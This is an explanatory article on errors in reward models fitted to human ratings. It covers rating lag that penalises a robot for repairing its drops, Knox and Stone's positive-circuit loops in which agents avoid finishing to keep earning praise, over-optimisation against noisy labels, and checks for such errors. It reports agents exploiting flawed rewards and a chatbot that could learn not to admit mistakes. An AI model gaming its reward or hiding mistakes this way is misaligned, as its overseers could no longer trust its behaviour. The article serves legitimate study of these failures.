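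The reward model scores each kind of step with the average true reward of the steps that came $d-d'$ steps before it. If the assumed lag $d'$ equals the true lag $d$, the score is correct. If the assumed lag is too long, $d-d'$ is negative and the step gets the reward of a later step.

The number of ratings doesn't appear in the formula. More ratings reduce the random error around the score but don't change the value it converges to.

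A developer may also spread each rating over several steps with credit weights $c_{d'}$ that add up to 1. If the true lag is $d$ with probability $p_d$, Deep TAMER's loss leads to

$$\hat r(x) = \sum_{d}\sum_{d'} p_d\,c_{d'}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x_{i-(d-d')}) \,\big|\, x_i = x\,\big]$$

The step's own reward has a weight of only $\sum_k p_k c_k$ in this sum. If the lag is constant and falls within a window of four equally weighted steps, that weight is one quarter. When the assumed weights are wrong, training with TAMER's loss generally converges to wrong scores too, though these are not simple averages.

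### A robot that learns not to pick up boxes

Suppose a robot carries boxes while its trainer rates every step with a slider. She leaves the slider at 0 unless the robot drops a box, which she rates −1, and her ratings always arrive two steps late. After a drop, the robot reaches down and picks the box up. The log contains 1,000 steps of carrying, 100 drops, 125 steps of reaching and 125 of picking up. Of the pickups, 100 (80%) come two steps after a drop, and in the other 25 the robot takes a box from a shelf. A conveyor belt loads all other boxes into its arms.

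| Kind of step | True reward | Score with no lag correction | Score with a window of 0 to 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Dropping | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Reaching down | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Picking up | 0 | −0.80 | −0.20 |

Without correction, four pickups in five receive the −1 meant for a drop, so their average rating is −0.8. The drops receive the ratings for carrying, which are 0. The model therefore learns to penalise pickups instead of drops. More data only makes this wrong average more precise. Its standard error is about 0.04 after 125 pickups and would be 0.004 after 12,500.

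The window, which uses Deep TAMER's loss, at least gives the drop the lowest score, but only by 0.05.

A robot trained on the uncorrected scores would get a higher predicted reward for dropping a box and driving off (0) than for taking one from the shelf and carrying it safely (−0.8). The trainer would rate the first −1 and the second 0.

The same can happen in a chat. If a user presses thumbs-down for a wrong answer just after the chatbot has corrected itself, the press counts against the correction. A chatbot trained with a reward model fitted to many such presses would learn not to admit mistakes.

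Too long a shift is also wrong, but it may do less harm. If the developer assumed a lag of three steps here, the penalty would fall on the carrying step before each drop, and carrying would score −0.1 on average. But a step just before a mistake may have helped cause it, which a step after it can't have done. A developer who can't measure the lag therefore has some reason to overestimate it.

### Why held-out ratings don't expose the error

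The usual test of a reward model, checking how well it predicts held-out ratings, would favor the wrong model here because the developer files those ratings with the same wrong lag. On another log like the one above, the uncorrected model would have a total squared error of 20. A model with the true rewards would have an error of 200, because it predicts −1 for 100 drops filed with a 0, and 0 for 100 pickups filed with a −1.

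Duan and colleagues report a similar failure in language models, caused by length and formatting instead of timing. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model correctly ranked 68.8% of held-out pairs from its own data source. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, it ranked only 33.6% correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. Their own model ranked 74.2% of held-out pairs correctly, but its published averages imply that it got only about 36% of the hard pairs right.

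Automatically cleaning the ratings can make a timing error worse. The 25 correct zeros for taking a box from the shelf fit the uncorrected model worst. If a program discards them as probable mistakes, the score for picking up falls from −0.8 to −1.

Adding a second reward model doesn't help either. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models together, with each choosing the low-loss pairs from which the other learned. When 40% of labels were flipped at random, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 64.4% to 74.4%. A single model that filtered its own data reached only 67.6%, which they attribute to the model reinforcing its own errors. Two models can correct each other when they make different mistakes, but two models fitted to the same late ratings would both give a low score to picking up.

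### What changes once the policy changes

On the original log, the uncorrected model even predicts the right total, because 125 pickups at −0.8 add up to −100, the same as 100 drops at −1. Sessions with more drops usually have more pickups, so the model would also rank most sessions correctly.

This works only because pickups usually follow drops, and training gives the robot a reason to stop picking boxes up. If it drops 100 boxes and leaves them where they fall, the predicted total rises from −100 to 0, while the true total remains −100. The model also attaches no penalty to dropping a box, so if driving fast earns even a small reward, the robot has no reason to slow down. If it dropped twice as many boxes, the true total would be −200 and the prediction would still be 0.

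Collecting new ratings shifts the error to different steps without removing it. Once the robot drives away after a drop, the trainer's −1, still two steps late, arrives while it is driving, so the refitted model gives driving a lower score by the same formula as before. DQN-TAMER keeps human ratings separate from the task's own rewards, which limits the damage only where the task has such rewards.

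### Praise that keeps an agent from finishing

Even correctly timed ratings can teach an agent the wrong goal if the agent adds them up over time. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) looked at 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. Of these, 45 had given more positive than negative reward, and one had given equal amounts. They included eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines per game.

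If an agent receives praise for most of its moves and its task ends when it reaches a goal, reaching the goal stops the praise. The agent may do better by never finishing if it can repeat a loop that earns more praise than blame each time. Knox and Stone call such a loop a *positive circuit*.

The loop's appeal depends on the *discount factor* $\gamma$, by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. An endless loop with an average reward of $\bar r$ per step is worth $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$. The table compares a loop that averages 0.5 per step with a direct path of 19 steps on which the trainer gives +1 for every step. The shortest path in Knox and Stone's grid world has this length.

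| Discount factor | Endless loop | Direct path to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 17.4 |
| 1 | Infinite | 19 |

The loop wins once the discount factor exceeds about 0.96, even though the trainer gave each step on the path twice as much praise.

Knox and Stone first tested this by training new agents on reward models from 19 Mountain Car trainers, using different discount factors. With a factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 did. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted praise per attempt with a factor of 1 than with 0. The original trainers had taught agents that considered only the immediate rating, so they might have rated differently if their agents had planned ahead.

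A second experiment therefore had 42 people train agents that used the tested discount factor from the start. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. Some trainers adapted by punishing more, and one remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit.

One remedy is a low discount factor. The agent then follows the ratings step by step but learns little about the goal, so the trainer has to direct every move. Knox and Stone rejected a second remedy, making every reward negative, because the agent would then try to end the task any way it can, even by failing.

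The researchers' preferred remedy for agents that plan ahead is to make the task *continuing*. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start and goes on collecting reward, so it loses nothing by finishing. With this change, agents with a discount factor of 0.99 succeeded at least as often as the others and also seemed to have learned where the goal was. Of the 19 that had learned the task, 18 reached the goal from all ten squares tested away from the usual path, and 9 still reached it after the researchers blocked that path. No agent with a factor below 0.9 reached the goal with that path blocked.

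The remedy worked less well when the agent couldn't plan over the whole grid, and most realistic tasks are too large for full planning. Agents that mainly updated their estimates for nearby squares took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for full planners. Familiar squares had positive values while unexplored ones stayed at zero, so the agent kept returning to the squares it knew.

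Reward models fitted to comparisons can have the same problem, because comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine what constant is added to the reward at each step. That constant affects whether the agent earns more reward by finishing or by carrying on in a task that ends, but it doesn't change the best policy in a continuing task.

In another test, Knox and Stone added a pit that also ended the attempt. Without the remedy of making the task continuing, agents with the weaker planner succeeded more often than agents with the full planner. Knox and Stone suspect the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits.

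### Optimising hard against noisy labels

*Over-optimisation* occurs when a policy's predicted reward keeps rising while the quality of its behaviour falls. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) observed this with ordinary PPO. Human evaluators found the language model better after 79 training steps but much worse after 158, although the predicted reward rose throughout. The paper also tested reward models trained on data with 15% label noise, the only level of added noise it tried. Every training method then scored lower than with cleaner data on a *gold* reward model, which stands in for people's true preferences.

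Zhang, Jing and colleagues varied the noise by flipping labels at random, then trained language models with DPO and had GPT-4 compare the outputs with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of wins, counting a tie as half a win.

| Labels flipped | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.0 | 71.0 | 68.5 |
| 20% | 83.5 | 69.5 | 56.0 |
| 40% | 78.5 | 76.0 | 46.5 |

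Noise hurt summaries most, which went from clearly better than the references to slightly worse. Harmlessness rose at 40% noise, which is odd because random flips add no information about what is harmful. Ties largely replaced losses, perhaps because weaker training signals made the model more cautious or just by chance.

These results don't show whether the noise prevented the models from learning the right preferences or only made them need more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* addresses this question by varying both the number of comparisons and how hard the policy optimises. It measures the second by the *KL divergence* $K$ between the optimised policy and the one it started from. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the improvement in true reward can't exceed

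$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Past a certain point, more optimisation brings no further benefit unless the developer also collects more data. Because of the logarithm, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, justify only about twice as large a $K$.

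The paper proves that Bradley–Terry noise, in which raters err mostly on close pairs, leaves this growth pattern intact and lowers only the improvement a developer can count on. The experiments were consistent with this. The researchers used a reward model to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold reward it reached. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with noise that changed about a third of the labels. The researchers suspect that noisy labels need more data before the pattern becomes clear. They didn't train any policies, and a large reward model supplied all the preferences.

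Such noise mainly slows learning because the better answer still wins more than half the time. That can stop being true when the flip rate depends on the pair, as Xu and colleagues assume. If a pair's flip rate is above one half, the worse answer wins more often, and collecting more data reinforces the error. This can happen even when the overall flip rate is low. For example, if raters get 60% of labels wrong on one pair in twenty and 10% on the rest, the overall rate is only 12.5%.

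Optimising hard against the reward model makes such rare errors common. Suppose 5% of a policy's answers have a fault that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else. If the reward model picks the best of 10 answers, it will choose a faulty one 40% of the time, and with 100 answers it will do so more than 99% of the time. The fault would barely lower the reward model's measured accuracy on ordinary answers.

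A systematic error does little harm if it preserves the order of the options. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* shifted ratings systematically, accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, close to the 84.3% without noise. A timing error can do more harm because it can reverse that order, as it did for dropping a box and picking one up.

A developer can't tell from an estimate of the overall noise which kind of error she has, and the estimates themselves vary. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* puts the noise in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, at 39%, while Zhang, Jing and colleagues put it at 20% to 30%.

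### Checking a fitted reward model

Four checks can expose a timing error. They follow from the calculations above, not from published tests.

**Plant events at known times, and vary what follows them.** The developer can script a few short sequences and add up the model's scores. Using the robot example:

| Planted sequence | Correct total | Total from the uncorrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Drop, reach down, pick up | −1 | −0.8 |
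| Drop, then stand still | −1 | 0 |
| Pick up from the shelf | 0 | −0.8 |

The first sequence hardly distinguishes the two models because it repeats the pattern in the training data. The other two show the error immediately because they separate the mistake from the repair. For a chatbot, the developer could score a false answer with no correction after it, and a correction on its own.

The model can be refit at several shifts, and each refit should use the same shift for training and held-out ratings. The table gives the total squared error for a log like the robot's.

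| Assumed lag | Step that gets the penalty | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | Picking up | 20 |
| 1 step | Reaching down | 20 |
| 2 steps (correct) | Dropping | 0 |
| 3 steps | Carrying | 90 |

Comparing results across shifts can show that the lag is wrong, which a single held-out score can't do. The comparison works here because of the 25 boxes from the shelf. If every pickup had followed a drop, lags of 0, 1 and 2 would all have fit perfectly, and only new behaviour could have distinguished them. If the steps that score badly change a lot from one shift to the next, that is a warning even when the errors are similar.

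The developer can inspect the scores of single steps by listing the kinds of step that score lowest and checking what happened just before them. If many are repairs, apologies or other responses to a mistake, the ratings probably came late. She should also look up the scores of obvious mistakes, since a mistake that scores 0 won't appear in a list of the highest or lowest scores. If the agent adds up rewards, she should also look for loops of steps whose scores have a positive total.

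Researchers can collect a few carefully timed labels by having raters pause a recording at a marked step and judge that step alone, which removes the lag. If these ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 25 has a standard error of 0.1, small enough to distinguish a true value of 0 from a score of −0.8.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues suggest relabelling a random 5% of the data to estimate the noise. In the robot's log, that would be about 68 steps, including only about six pickups and five drops. To find timing errors, the developer should choose steps by kind and include the steps just before those with low scores. She also needs new labels after each round of policy training. The original recordings contain no case of a robot dropping a box and driving away, so even labelling every step in them would not show what the model gets wrong about that behaviour.
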